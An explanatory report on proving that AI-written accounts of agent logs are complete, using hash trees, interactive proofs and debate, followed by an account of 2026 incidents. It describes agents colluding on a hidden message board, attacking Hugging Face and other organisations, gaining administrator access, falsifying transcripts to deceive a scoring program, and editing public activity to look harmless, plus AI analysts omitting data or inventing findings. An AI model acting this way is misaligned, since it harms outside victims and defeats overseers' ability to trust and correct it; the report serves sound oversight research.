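Devanbu and colleagues show that the length of the proof grows in proportion to the size of the answer, and only slightly with the size of the database. A tree over a million rows has about 20 levels, so it takes about 20 hashes to connect one row to the root. With a billion rows, it takes about 30.

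With an agent record, the logging software would take the owner's role and the AI that writes the account would take the publisher's. Suppose the software marks every email to an outside address, sorts the record by that mark, and signs the root. The account reports 12 outside emails, and its proof consists of the 12 entries, the next entry in the sorted list, and at most about 40 hashes. A computer can check the proof instantly, and a person can read the 12 emails in an hour. If the AI had left one out, the proof would fail. Random sampling would take about 950,000 checks to have a 95% chance of finding a single omitted email.

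The method of Devanbu and colleagues needs a separate tree for each way of sorting the data, and it reveals the row just outside the answer. In an example from Pang and colleagues, a human resources executive is allowed to see only the records of employees who earn less than 9,000, but the proof would also show employee B's salary of 12,100. The method of Pang and colleagues proves that the next salary is over the limit without revealing it. It also handles questions about fields that the owner hasn't sorted, such as an employee's department. Such a method would help an outside checker who is allowed to verify how often agents opened payroll files but not to read the rest of the log.

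*Verifying Completeness of Relational Query Answers from Online Servers* (Pang and Tan, 2008) extends proofs of completeness to totals and reports low overheads in tests. A proven count of the entries that agents added to each shared file could reveal that they had copied the staff directory one phone number at a time.

A hash tree can also protect a layered account. Suppose an AI labels each action as an incident or not while writing the first-level summaries, and software signs the labelled list. The AI would then have to prove that the final account includes every labelled incident. In the earlier case where three summarising steps lost four, three and three incidents, this requirement would expose the six lost in the later steps. The first four never received a label, so the proof wouldn't cover them.

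### Random questions about a long calculation

Some exact questions need more than a sorted list. For example, testing a rule that applies to every pair of actions would take about 500 billion comparisons for a million actions. The author could run them all and report that no pair broke the rule, but the checker would want to verify this without repeating the work.

*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017), the full version of a 2008 paper, gives an *interactive proof* for this. The checker's computer (the verifier) sends random questions to the author's computer (the prover), and a prover whose claim is false can pass only by luck.

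A record of four actions is enough to show the idea. Give each action two labels, x and y, which are each 0 or 1, and suppose that the only incident is the action with x = 0 and y = 1. The formula

f(x, y) = (1 − x) × y

equals 1 for that action and 0 for the other three, so adding up its four values counts the incidents. The prover falsely claims that the total is 0.

1. The verifier asks for the total as a formula in x alone, which has to be a straight line. The true line is f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) = 1 − x. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 1, which would expose the false claim, so the prover sends a false line that is always 0.
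2. The verifier picks a random number, say x = 7, and asks for f(7, y) as a formula in y. The two values of this formula at y = 0 and y = 1 have to add up to 0, to match the false line. The true formula is −6y, whose values add up to −6, so the prover has to lie again and sends another line that is always 0.
3. The verifier picks y = 4 and works out f(7, 4) from the record. The result is −24 instead of 0, and the verifier rejects the claim.

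No action has the labels 7 and 4, but the formula still has a value there, and a lie about one action changes the formula's value at almost every point. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so with two labels, if the verifier picks each number from a billion possibilities, the prover's chance of escaping detection is at most about two in a billion. A million actions require about 20 rounds, because 20 labels of 0 or 1 can distinguish about a million actions.

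In this example the verifier could have counted the incidents itself just as easily, but the method saves work when the calculation is much longer than the record. Goldwasser and colleagues arrange the calculation in layers of additions and multiplications, where each layer uses the results of the one below. The verifier starts from the claimed result and uses random questions to reduce a claim about one layer to a claim about the next layer down. The last claim is about the record itself, so the verifier can check it directly.

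For a record of length n and a calculation of S operations in d layers, the verifier's running time is

n × poly(d, log S)

where poly stands for a polynomial, such as a square or a cube. The verifier has to read the record once, but the number of operations matters only through its logarithm. The 500 billion comparisons can all run side by side, and about 40 further layers can combine their results, so this calculation suits the method well. The checker pays for computing but no human time. The prover has to do more work than the calculation alone would take.

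Interaction also helps with the Boolean circuits mentioned earlier. Some circuits never output a yes, but no known method gives a short written proof of this for every such circuit. A verifier can check the claim by asking a prover questions, but even an honest prover may need an impossibly long calculation to answer. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore restrict their method to questions the prover can answer in a reasonable time.

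They also describe later methods that spare the verifier from reading the whole record each time. In one, the verifier processes the record once and can then check the answers to many questions quickly. In another, the verifier reads only a small part of the record, but learns only that the record is *close* to one for which the claim is true. A record with ten incidents in a million actions is very close to a record with none, so the second method is no use for finding omissions.

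Running an AI reader is a calculation too, so in principle a company could prove that a particular model read all million actions and flagged only 1,090 of them. Even with that proof, the model could have failed to recognise an incident.

### Proofs about overall patterns

An account may also make claims about how agents' actions are distributed, such as that their web requests went to about 600,000 different websites. A checker working alone needs close to N random samples to estimate such a figure, where N is the number of possible websites. *Verifying The Unseen* (Herman and Rothblum, 2022) shows that far fewer samples are enough if an untrusted prover who knows the whole distribution answers the checker's questions.

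*Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties* explains that the verifier will very probably accept a claim that is approximately correct and reject one that is far from correct, whatever strategy the prover uses.

The next table shows how the number of samples grows with N. It leaves out constant factors, the effect of the required precision and, in the middle two rows, logarithmic factors, so the figures are useful only for comparison.

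| Task | Samples grow with | For a million possible websites |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the number of websites alone | N / log N | 72,000 |
| Verify a claim about it using public questions | N^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Verify a claim about it using secret questions | √N | 1,000 |
| Verify that requests are far from evenly spread | No growth | A fixed number |

The √N comes from the need to see repeated websites in the sample. If the requests are spread evenly over a million websites, 1,000 random requests will contain on average about 0.5 matching pairs, meaning two requests to the same website. If they are spread over only 100,000 websites, there will be about five pairs. With far fewer samples, the checker would usually see no repeats in either case and couldn't tell the two cases apart.

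A prover can't lower this limit when the claim is that the requests are evenly spread. Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026) repeat the reason in *Verification of Statistical Properties*: the checker could work out all of an honest prover's answers without help, so those answers can't replace samples. Adding provers with the same data doesn't lower the limit either, so a company couldn't reduce the work by having several AIs vouch for the claim.

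The opposite claim, that a distribution is far from even, is much easier to prove. Canonne and colleagues show that a prover can establish it with a fixed number of samples, however large N is. A guessing game illustrates how. The checker secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to draw a real request from the record or pick one of the million websites at random. The prover sees only the website and guesses which method produced it. If all real requests went to 100,000 websites, a prover who knows the list will guess correctly 95% of the time. If the requests were evenly spread, no prover could do better than 50%. After 20 rounds, an honest prover will almost certainly have at least 15 correct guesses, while someone guessing blindly has a 2% chance of that.

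A suspicious concentration of requests is therefore cheap to prove, while an assurance that there is none costs more.

Herman and Rothblum (2025), in *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property*, extend the method to almost any property that a computer could work out from a full description of the distribution. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples is about

√N / ρ²

where ρ is the smallest difference the checker wants to detect. It measures how far the claimed and real shares can differ for any group of websites. For a million websites and a difference of 10 percentage points, the formula gives 100,000 samples.

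This precision is far too low for rare incidents. In the running example, the ten omitted incidents make up 0.001% of the actions. Herman and Rothblum note that for differences below 1/√N, here 0.1%, the prover might as well send a complete description of the distribution. Even at 0.1%, the formula gives a billion samples, so the checker's computer would do better to read the whole record of a million actions.

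When the verifier's questions are public, it has no secrets to keep. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) attributes one such method, which needs more samples, to earlier work by Herman. The extra samples may still be worthwhile, because a standard technique can turn public questions into a written proof that requires no interaction with the prover. Whether the more general 2025 method can use public questions is an open problem.

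### Rewarding a second AI for finding omissions

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems on questions too hard to judge directly. Two AIs argue in front of a judge, and the winner earns a reward. In a debate over an account, one AI writes the account and the other earns a reward for each incident it shows to be missing. The judge then has to check only each alleged omission, which takes five minutes, instead of the claim that nothing is missing.

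In the running example, a second AI that named all ten omissions and nothing else would take up 50 minutes of the judge's time. But an AI that faced no penalty for false accusations would accuse the author of thousands of omissions, since some might be real. In the test described earlier, GPT-5.1 added words to more than half of the correct word lists, even without a reward for doing so.

A penalty for false accusations can limit this. Suppose a real omission earns 10 points and a false accusation costs 1. An accusation that has probability p of being right then earns on average

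10p − (1 − p)

which is positive if p is greater than 1/11. If the AI estimates its chances well, it will make no more than about 110 accusations for ten real omissions, and the judge can check those in about nine hours. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 10, the AI would stay silent about anything it was less than 91% sure of. Whoever sets these numbers therefore also decides which omissions people will hear about.

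The threat of exposure could also make the author report more incidents. Ideally, the second AI would then find nothing to add, but the judge couldn't tell whether the account was complete or the second AI had missed what was left out.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies a similar problem in economics, in which a decision-maker depends on people with an interest in the outcome. These people can withhold information, but what they do provide can be verified. A decision-maker who is well informed and thinks carefully about these people's motives may not need a second party.

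Suppose four companies had 0, 10, 50 and 100 incidents, and each can either publish its number or say nothing. If customers assume that a silent company had the average of 40, the companies with 0 and 10 will publish. Customers now know that the two silent companies average 75, so the company with 50 will publish too. Only the company with 100 stays silent, and customers can infer that it had the most incidents.

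This works because the customers know that each company has a number to publish. Someone reading an AI's account doesn't know that there was a payroll file, so they can't infer anything from its omission. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between interested parties is generally not enough for a decision-maker who is poorly informed or unsophisticated. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for prior knowledge. In theory, a second AI that is rewarded only for exposing the first comes close to this condition.

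### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

When a dispute involves too much material for the judge to read, the two AIs can narrow it down through *recursive debate*. The first AI divides the question into smaller ones and answers each. The second AI picks an answer it considers wrong, and they repeat the process on that smaller question until it is small enough for the judge. In a layered account, the second AI would pick the second-level summary, then the first-level summary, then the action where the omission lies. The judge would need 15 minutes to read all three.

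In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described the *obfuscated arguments* problem, a way for a dishonest AI to defeat this method. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras explain that the first AI can split a question into smaller ones so that only one of its answers is wrong and neither AI can feasibly find it.

Their example, which they credit to Barnes, is whether a number is prime. Suppose the first AI claims that 8,051 is prime because it has no factor from 2 to 29, none from 30 to 59 and none from 60 to 89. The last of these claims is wrong, because 83 × 97 = 8,051. The second AI can easily find the mistake when the number is this small. If the number has 600 digits, a computer can quickly establish that it isn't prime, but finding a factor may be practically impossible. The second AI then knows that the argument is wrong but can't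 identify which claim is false.

The judge has no good way to decide such a dispute. Accepting every argument in which the second AI can't locate a mistake would let dishonest arguments through, but rejecting every argument that the second AI insists has a mistake somewhere would rule out honest ones too.

In *prover–estimator debate*, the second AI gives each of the first AI's answers a probability of being right, so it doesn't have to pick out the wrong one. If the first AI has given 1,000 answers and one of them is wrong, the second AI can rate each at 99.9%. These estimates imply that one answer is wrong on average, so the judge has a reason to doubt the conclusion. The first AI can't show that any of the estimates is too low unless it can tell the right answers from the wrong one. The first AI could use the same trick again within one of the answers, but according to Brown-Cohen and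 colleagues, the second AI's estimate would then be off by at most 1/1,000², or one in a million.

The second AI doesn't need any of this for a single incident, because it can read every action and point to the one responsible. Obfuscation is a greater danger with patterns. Suppose a copy of the staff directory turns up at a rival company, so the second AI knows that agents leaked it. The author divides the record into 10,000 groups of actions and states that none of them leaked the directory. If the second AI can't tell which group is responsible, it can still give each one a 0.01% chance of containing the leak, and the judge can reject the account without knowing where the leak was.

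Prover–estimator debate has a guarantee only for stable arguments, roughly those whose conclusions don't change when the estimates contain small errors. A claim that nothing was omitted seems to fit this condition poorly, because with 10,000 groups, an error of 0.01 percentage points in each estimate is enough to change the expected number of leaks from zero to one.

### Vague rules, missing entries and friendly opponents

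Hash trees and interactive proofs can show that an account is complete only if an exact rule defines what it must include, and "important" is not an exact rule. Suppose 60 of the 100 incidents in the running example can be identified by exact rules, such as a ban on emails to outside addresses. The author could prove that the account includes all 60, but identifying the other 40 would require judgement.

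Debate is more useful here, because the judge doesn't have to define importance in advance and only rules on the cases the second AI brings up. The second AI can also object to the rules themselves, for example by pointing out that a rule about outside emails misses a document that an agent shared through a public link. But the judge's rulings may be inconsistent. In the study of clinical notes, two AI models without written criteria barely agreed on what was important. Writing down each ruling would gradually produce criteria for later cases.

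None of these proofs covers actions that the software never recorded. Devanbu and colleagues call an answer complete if it contains everything the owner's database would have returned. In the shared-folder example, a proof would cover the 48 recorded actions but reveal nothing about the other two.

A signed root protects the record against later changes, because an agent that edits an old entry can't produce a matching root. But Devanbu and colleagues designed their method for data that rarely change, and agents add entries constantly. The logging software would have to sign a new root every few minutes, and an agent with access to the log could still change entries before the next signature. To cover missing entries, a bank could sign a hash tree of its own list of payments. The AI would then have to prove that its account includes every payment on the bank's list that meets an exact rule,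 even if the agents' log omits it.

A second AI may also share the first one's blind spots, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes. The two may also share interests if one company runs both. A company that prefers a short list of incidents could choose a weak opponent or set a high penalty for false accusations. In court, each side picks its own lawyers, and the nearest equivalent would be to let an outsider, such as a customer whose data the agents handled, choose the second AI and its rewards. That AI would need access to the record, which the company may be unwilling to give.

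A checker can test the second AI by deleting reported incidents from a copy of the account. The arithmetic is the same as for planted incidents, but nobody has to invent the incidents. However, the first AI found all the deleted incidents, so they are probably easier to find than the ones it missed.

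## What happened when investigators relied on AI accounts of a real incident?

In the summer of 2026, three researchers had to work out what more than a thousand AI agents had done over several days. The record was far too long for them to read, so other AI agents read it and reported on it. The researchers traced a sample of 100 messages to estimate how much of the agents' activity the record contained. They had no similar estimate of how much the AI accounts left out, and their spot-checks missed some errors for a while.

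### Three people and a thousand pages

In early July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises, some of which turned out to be impossible. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised board. They used it to look for ways to cheat, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

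Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describe their investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 30 July and 16 August. By the third visit they had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Many were millions of tokens long. They also had 1.2 million message board entries. Most of these were fragments of files, and the investigators identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages.

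If the transcripts averaged only a million tokens each, one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 32 years to read them. AI models could in principle read the same text in under four minutes at the limit OpenAI set for the last visit, 400 million tokens a minute. OpenAI provided the computing for free, and the investigators used about $400,000 worth, or $67,000 for each day on site.

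Most of the AI analysts were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, often in charge of sub-agents of their own. The investigators used them for 12 *sweeps*, each of which searched all the transcripts for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or tampering with transcripts. A sweep worked in layers:

1. GPT-5.6 Sol read each stretch of transcript and listed the entries that showed the behaviour, with an explanation and a rating from 1 to 5.
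2. An AI analyst read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, and went back to some of the transcripts.
3. The analyst wrote a report on how common the behaviour was and described the most notable cases.
4. The investigators read the report and looked up some of the passages themselves.

If the model failed to list an incident in the first step, the people at the end were unlikely to learn of it. The AI analysts also wrote well over a thousand pages in total, and the investigators did not have time to read much of the final analysis from three of the 12 sweeps. Two of those sweeps covered how the agents cooperated, and the third covered how they evaded security checks.

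### Did the transcripts include the attackers?

The first 285 or so transcripts came from OpenAI's search for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face. The investigators couldn't tell from these transcripts how many others were missing. But the message board was a separate record, and some agent must have written each message on it. The investigators could therefore use tracing to check whether messages on the board had a matching action in the transcripts.

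On their second visit they carried out the test in four steps:

1. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, leaving out fragments of files.
2. They identified the messages about the attack on Hugging Face, of which there were 15.
3. An AI analyst searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one.
4. They counted how many of the 15 had a known author.

The analyst traced only three of the 15 sampled messages to the agents that wrote them. Because the sample is small, this result is compatible with a traceable share of anywhere from 4% to 48%. Even at the upper end, more than half of the messages about the attack came from agents whose transcripts the investigators had never seen.

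OpenAI then searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and found six of the 15 messages, so the first search had missed at least half of those the transcripts contained. It also repeated the test with 2,000 random messages. About 300 were clearly about the attack, and OpenAI could trace 25% of those. The true share was probably slightly higher, because this search also missed some.

The investigators had proposed a broader set of data on 3 August, before the second visit. OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing set because reconstructing everything would have taken much longer. After the test, OpenAI invited the investigators back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time it used a simple rule, selecting transcripts from that week's exercises if they contained the board's address and the prefix agents put on their messages.

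The investigators drew another 100 messages, on any subject, and had an AI analyst trace them. It found the exact action that wrote 93 of them. For six more, it found the agent but not the action, usually because the transcript ended too early or a reset had erased part of it. (The report's own breakdown adds up to 101, so one message may appear in it twice.)

| Test | Messages traced | Author found | 95% range for the true share |
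|---|---|---|---|
| First set, AI analyst's search | 15 about the attack | 3 | 4% to 48% |
| First set, OpenAI's further search | The same 15 | 6 | 16% to 68% |
| First set, OpenAI's larger test | About 300 about the attack | About 25% | 20% to 30% |
| Wider set, AI analyst's search | 100 on any subject | 99 | 95% to nearly 100% |

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in the wider set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because by the formula given earlier, one miss in 100 is compatible with 4.7% of messages coming from agents outside the set. Parts of many transcripts are missing, so the researchers also estimate that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity. The 93 exact matches are compatible with a share of 86% to 97%, and a separate calculation put the activity lost to resets at 3%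 to 4%.

The use of an AI for the tracing matters less than one might expect. If the AI overlooks a match, the record looks less complete than it is, as happened with the first 15 messages. An invented match would make the record look too complete, but a person can catch it by opening the transcript at the place the AI cites. Checking all 93 exact matches at five minutes each would take less than eight hours, so people can verify the test's result about 1,300 very long transcripts in a day.

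### What the message test could not show

The test covers only agents that used the board, so it would miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without posting there. OpenAI's rule for choosing transcripts would probably have left that agent out as well. Hugging Face's own forensic analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Tracing a sample of those actions to the transcripts would have tested for attackers that never used the board, though Hugging Face's logs might also have had gaps because the agents had got deep into its systems.

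The agents also had some control over the board. The investigators saw agents try to delete or change messages, but never saw an attempt succeed. However, OpenAI says agents had gained administrator access to the system behind the board by 19 July, and it copied the board on 20 July. Any message an agent deleted before then would be missing from the copy, so the investigators could not have sampled it.

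Some agents communicated elsewhere, such as through outside file-sharing services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that passed through the same software. Wijk and colleagues found this estimate plausible but did not examine it carefully. They also worked directly only with entries that began with the agents' usual prefix. An OpenAI researcher helped them look into the other 18.8 million entries, which did not seem to be intentional communication.

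Within those limits, the wider set changed the findings considerably. On earlier visits, the investigators had taken a word that kept appearing in messages to be the name of a project phase. The fuller transcripts showed that it was the name of one of the main organisers, an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to other agents.

The message test measured only record coverage, though, not how completely the AI analysts reported what was in the transcripts.

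### Errors that spot-checks missed

The investigators had difficulty checking the AI analysts' work by hand. Messages and pieces of reasoning often made little sense without a lot of surrounding context, and the reports didn't always highlight the most important findings. Several errors therefore went unnoticed for a time.

One analyst left a large amount of data out of a figure for an early draft. Checking individual points in the figure might not have revealed this, because the remaining points could all have been correct. Comparing the number of entries before and after processing would probably have caught the omission.

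Another analyst made up differences between two sets of transcripts and reported them. Because the claim was false, vouching could expose it, but only if someone chose to look up that particular claim.

In a third case, the AI analyst reported the facts but described them misleadingly. An agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private software project at Hugging Face, and had given the change a harmless-sounding label. The analyst didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first may have made the behaviour sound *too* concerning. It argued that other agents on the board had approved the change, and that the agent may have believed it had the owner's permission.

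The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so a second copy of the same model was a weak check on the first. The problem is also hard to measure, because each statement in a charitable account can be true even when the account gives the wrong impression. A person has to read the underlying passage to notice this.

The most serious miss was that some agents had found ways to falsify their transcripts. They could change the output recorded for a command, and in some cases run a different command from the one shown. They wanted to deceive a scoring program that they wrongly believed would read the transcripts. In one test, a transcript shows a harmless command followed by text that the command could not have produced.

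An earlier sweep for deception had missed this. The investigators came across examples while following up that sweep's results, and added a sweep for transcript tampering. The new sweep and the follow-up work found clear evidence of falsified output in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The new sweep missed several cases the investigators already knew about, including one by the agent that had started the message board, so the true number is probably higher.

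The results also depended on how broadly each sweep defined the behaviour. By the final sweep's estimate, at least 20% of agents had a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were about 50%, using looser criteria that also counted other attempts to interfere with the scoring.

### Which results could the investigators check?

Some of the AI analysts' work could be checked against known answers. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the analysts estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time. To test the method, they hid a known time, estimated it from the others, and compared the two. Over about 139,000 such tests, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. OpenAI also supplied the correct times for 20 actions, and the analysts' estimates were at most a few minutes off.

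This is good evidence for estimated times that are close to known times, but the tests were mostly in parts of transcripts with many known times. Estimates could be wrong by hours near the start or end of a transcript, or where known times are far apart. The worst error in the tests was about nine hours.

A sweep that produces few results is also easy to check. The investigators swept all the transcripts for agents that had considered warning a human about the hacking. The sweep found ten possible cases, three to six of which were real, and none of those agents acted on the idea. People can read ten cases in about an hour, but this doesn't reveal any that the sweep missed.

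No such check was available for the agents' motives. An AI analyst listed the apparent reasons why 100 agents joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. It found that 97 wanted information about the scoring program or access to it, and that this was the main motive for about 60. These figures support one of the report's central conclusions, but the investigators had no time to inspect the classifications in detail. If someone had read the reasoning of 30 of these agents, chosen at random, and agreed with the analyst each time, they could have been 95% confident, by the rule of three, that at most about 10% of the labels were wrong.

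In another case, a program that sorted messages by topic often failed to distinguish attempts to tamper with transcripts from attempts to trick the scoring program directly. The investigators therefore merged the two categories, which made their chart less detailed but less likely to mislead.

### Would they have noticed deliberate deception?

All the falsified output that Wijk and colleagues found came from small tests that were easy to spot. They acknowledge that successful tampering might leave no sign in a transcript. But they think such tampering is unlikely, because agents would probably have left some cases of intermediate skill before reaching that level, and the researchers saw none. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the sweep being able to find the intermediate cases, and tampering often took place in background processes that GPT-5.6 Sol had trouble following.

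The investigators could not rule out that the AI analysts were deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol, which they used for the analysis, was also one of the two models in the incident and accounted for about 5% of the agents. Reading so much about agents working together against the rules might also have made it more inclined to protect them. The investigators did not notice the model lying, but they aren't confident that they would have. They could have planted known deceptive acts in copies of the transcripts to measure how often it failed to report them.

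Using a different model might have reduced the risk of collusion, though models from different companies miss many of the same things. Better instructions helped somewhat. The investigators still think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI analysts' errors and written more useful reports.

Wijk and colleagues say that, given the amount of data and the time they had, a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI. However, they are less confident in their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

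### Access on OpenAI's terms

Shortly before the investigation, METR published its view of what independent investigators need to investigate this kind of incident thoroughly. The Decoder summarises the proposal, and the right-hand column shows what the three investigators had.

| What METR said investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents |
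| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them supplied for the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

OpenAI had locked away the unreleased model after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The agreement limited the inquiry to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July. The inquiry did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. It also excluded the part of the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems that happened after 13 July.

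OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators' private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the text notes it.

Some outside readers objected that a report can't be called independent if the company under investigation can cut passages and decide whether the investigators may return. Others thought the scope was far too narrow, or pointed out that the method would fail completely if the models were conspiring, because one of them was doing the analysis.

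The investigators took no payment apart from the free computing. They acknowledge a different pressure, that a bad experience could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, but that they stand by their conclusions.

OpenAI did let the investigators publish some unflattering results, including that its first selection of transcripts contained less than half of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI confirmed this with a larger test of its own. This suggests that the terms restricted which questions the investigators could ask more than they changed the answers. Readers can't easily confirm that, because they have the report but not the transcripts.

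### Two other reviews from the same summer

OpenAI was slow to start investigating. According to The Decoder, it took OpenAI at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, which had by then contacted the FBI. Around the same time, two other organisations found unauthorised actions by agents in their own tests.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve hacking exercises with open access to the internet. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Agents based on Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to argue for it, but the project's maintainer rejected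 it.

The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI had no dedicated monitoring of the agents during the tests. It learned of the problem on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, then reviewed them all over the following hours and days using automated scanning and expert analysis. Reviewing every run is practical when there are 122. If an expert needed two hours for each, one person could read them all in about six weeks, and a team could do it in days.

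AISI says the 19 were not separate incidents, and most belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. After someone challenged its code, that agent also edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless, so anyone who relied only on the public page could have misunderstood what it had done.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a much larger search. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 past test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents across six runs. Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In most of the runs it believed, at least at first, that they were part of the exercise.

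A person would have had to read about 55,000 randomly chosen runs for a 95% chance of finding even one of the six. The AI-driven search was far quicker, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case.

| Review | What the reviewers examined | How they read it | How the problem came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wijk and colleagues | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million board entries | AI sweeps, with people reading selected passages | OpenAI realised after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI | At least a week |
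| AISI | 122 runs | Automated scanning and expert analysis | A network alert | Up to three days |
| Anthropic | 141,006 runs | AI-driven search | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | About three months for the earliest case |

The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dates from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything. In another incident, Claude uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The registry's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but Anthropic didn't learn of the incident until its own review. A company therefore can't count on outside complaints to reveal what its agents have done.

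In a letter, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress complained that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught these incidents. The letter also refers to an earlier question about evidence other than transcripts. In its September assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release model checks had given it no warning of misalignment this severe.

Anthropic says it and the partner that ran the tests could have examined transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Network logs would have been especially useful because Anthropic believed the tests had no internet access. A single logged connection to an outside address would have disproved this, and a checker could have found it without reading any transcripts.

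## How does the total cost grow with the size of the system?

OpenAI's investigators had to explain one incident, which involved about 1,300 transcripts and $400,000 worth of computing. A company that wants to check its agents all year has far more to review. Some checks take the same time regardless of the record's size, but the time needed to search for omissions can grow as fast as the record does.

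### The same checks at three sizes

Suppose three systems produce records of 10,000, one million and 100 million actions. Each record contains 100 incidents, and each account contains 200 claims and omits ten of the incidents. The table gives the human hours for five kinds of check, assuming each reading takes five minutes. As before, the AI reader detects 90% of incidents and falsely flags 0.1% of ordinary actions.

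| Check | 10,000 actions | 1,000,000 actions | 100,000,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vouching for 200 claims | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Bounding the incident rate at 1% | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Following one drill-down path | 17 | 25 | 33 |
| Reviewing an AI reader's flags | 8 | 91 | 8,300 |
| Random search with a 95% chance of meeting one omission | 216 | 21,600 | 2.2 million |

The time for vouching depends on the number of claims, and the time for bounding a rate depends on the rate, so neither grows with the record. (In the smallest record, incidents make up exactly 1% of actions, so the 299 checks would usually find one and correctly fail to establish the bound.) A drill-down path through groups of 100 needs 100 more readings each time the record grows a hundredfold. Most flags in a large record are false alarms, so the number of flags rises almost in proportion to the record's size. The time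 for the random search rises fully in proportion, because the ten omissions become a smaller share of the actions as the record grows.

When the number of random checks stays the same as the record grows, the checks become less likely to reveal an omission. If ten entries are omitted, the 299 checks for the 1% bound have a 26% chance of including at least one of them in the smallest record, 0.3% in the middle record and 0.003% in the largest.

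Anthropic's agents take 100 million actions in about three days at the pace estimated earlier. If every 100 million actions include ten omissions, a random search at this standard would take about 130,000 people working full time, while reviewing an AI reader's flags would take about 500.

Computing is less of an obstacle. At the rate Zhang and colleagues measured for full reading, 100 million actions come to about 590 billion tokens. Under the computing limit OpenAI set for the investigators' last visit, an AI could read them in about a day.

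### Ten omissions, or ten in every million?

The last row of the table assumes that the number of omissions stays at ten. If omissions grow with the system, the largest record has 1,000 of them, and a random search needs about 299,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding one. Those checks take about 24,900 hours, compared with 2.2 million hours if the record has only ten omissions. The number of checks is only 15% higher than the 259,000 needed for ten omissions in a million actions.

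Both searches find about three omissions on average, which leaves seven undetected in the million-action record and 997 in the larger one. The search of the larger record is relatively quick because it is meant to establish a weaker claim.

The checker therefore has to decide how many omissions would be too many. Someone worried about sloppy summaries may accept more omissions from a larger system, as long as the rate stays low, and can then treat the cost of searching as nearly fixed. Someone worried about agents stealing customer data will probably consider ten omitted thefts too many in a system of any size, so they have to use the figures in the table.

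Other parts of checking take longer if the number of incidents grows with the system. The largest record would contain 10,000 incidents, and an account that reported 9,000 of them in separate claims would take about 760 hours to vouch for. Few people would read such an account, so the AI would have to group the incidents, which gives it another chance to leave some out.

### What 250 hours buy

Most organisations will set a budget for human checking and accept whatever assurance it provides. The next table shows what 250 hours, or 3,000 checks, can achieve when each record has ten omissions.

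| Result of 3,000 checks | 10,000 actions | 1,000,000 actions | 100,000,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a random search meets an omission | 97% | 3% | 0.03% |
| Omissions still possible if it meets none | 8 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of an AI reader's flags that people can review | All | All | 3% |
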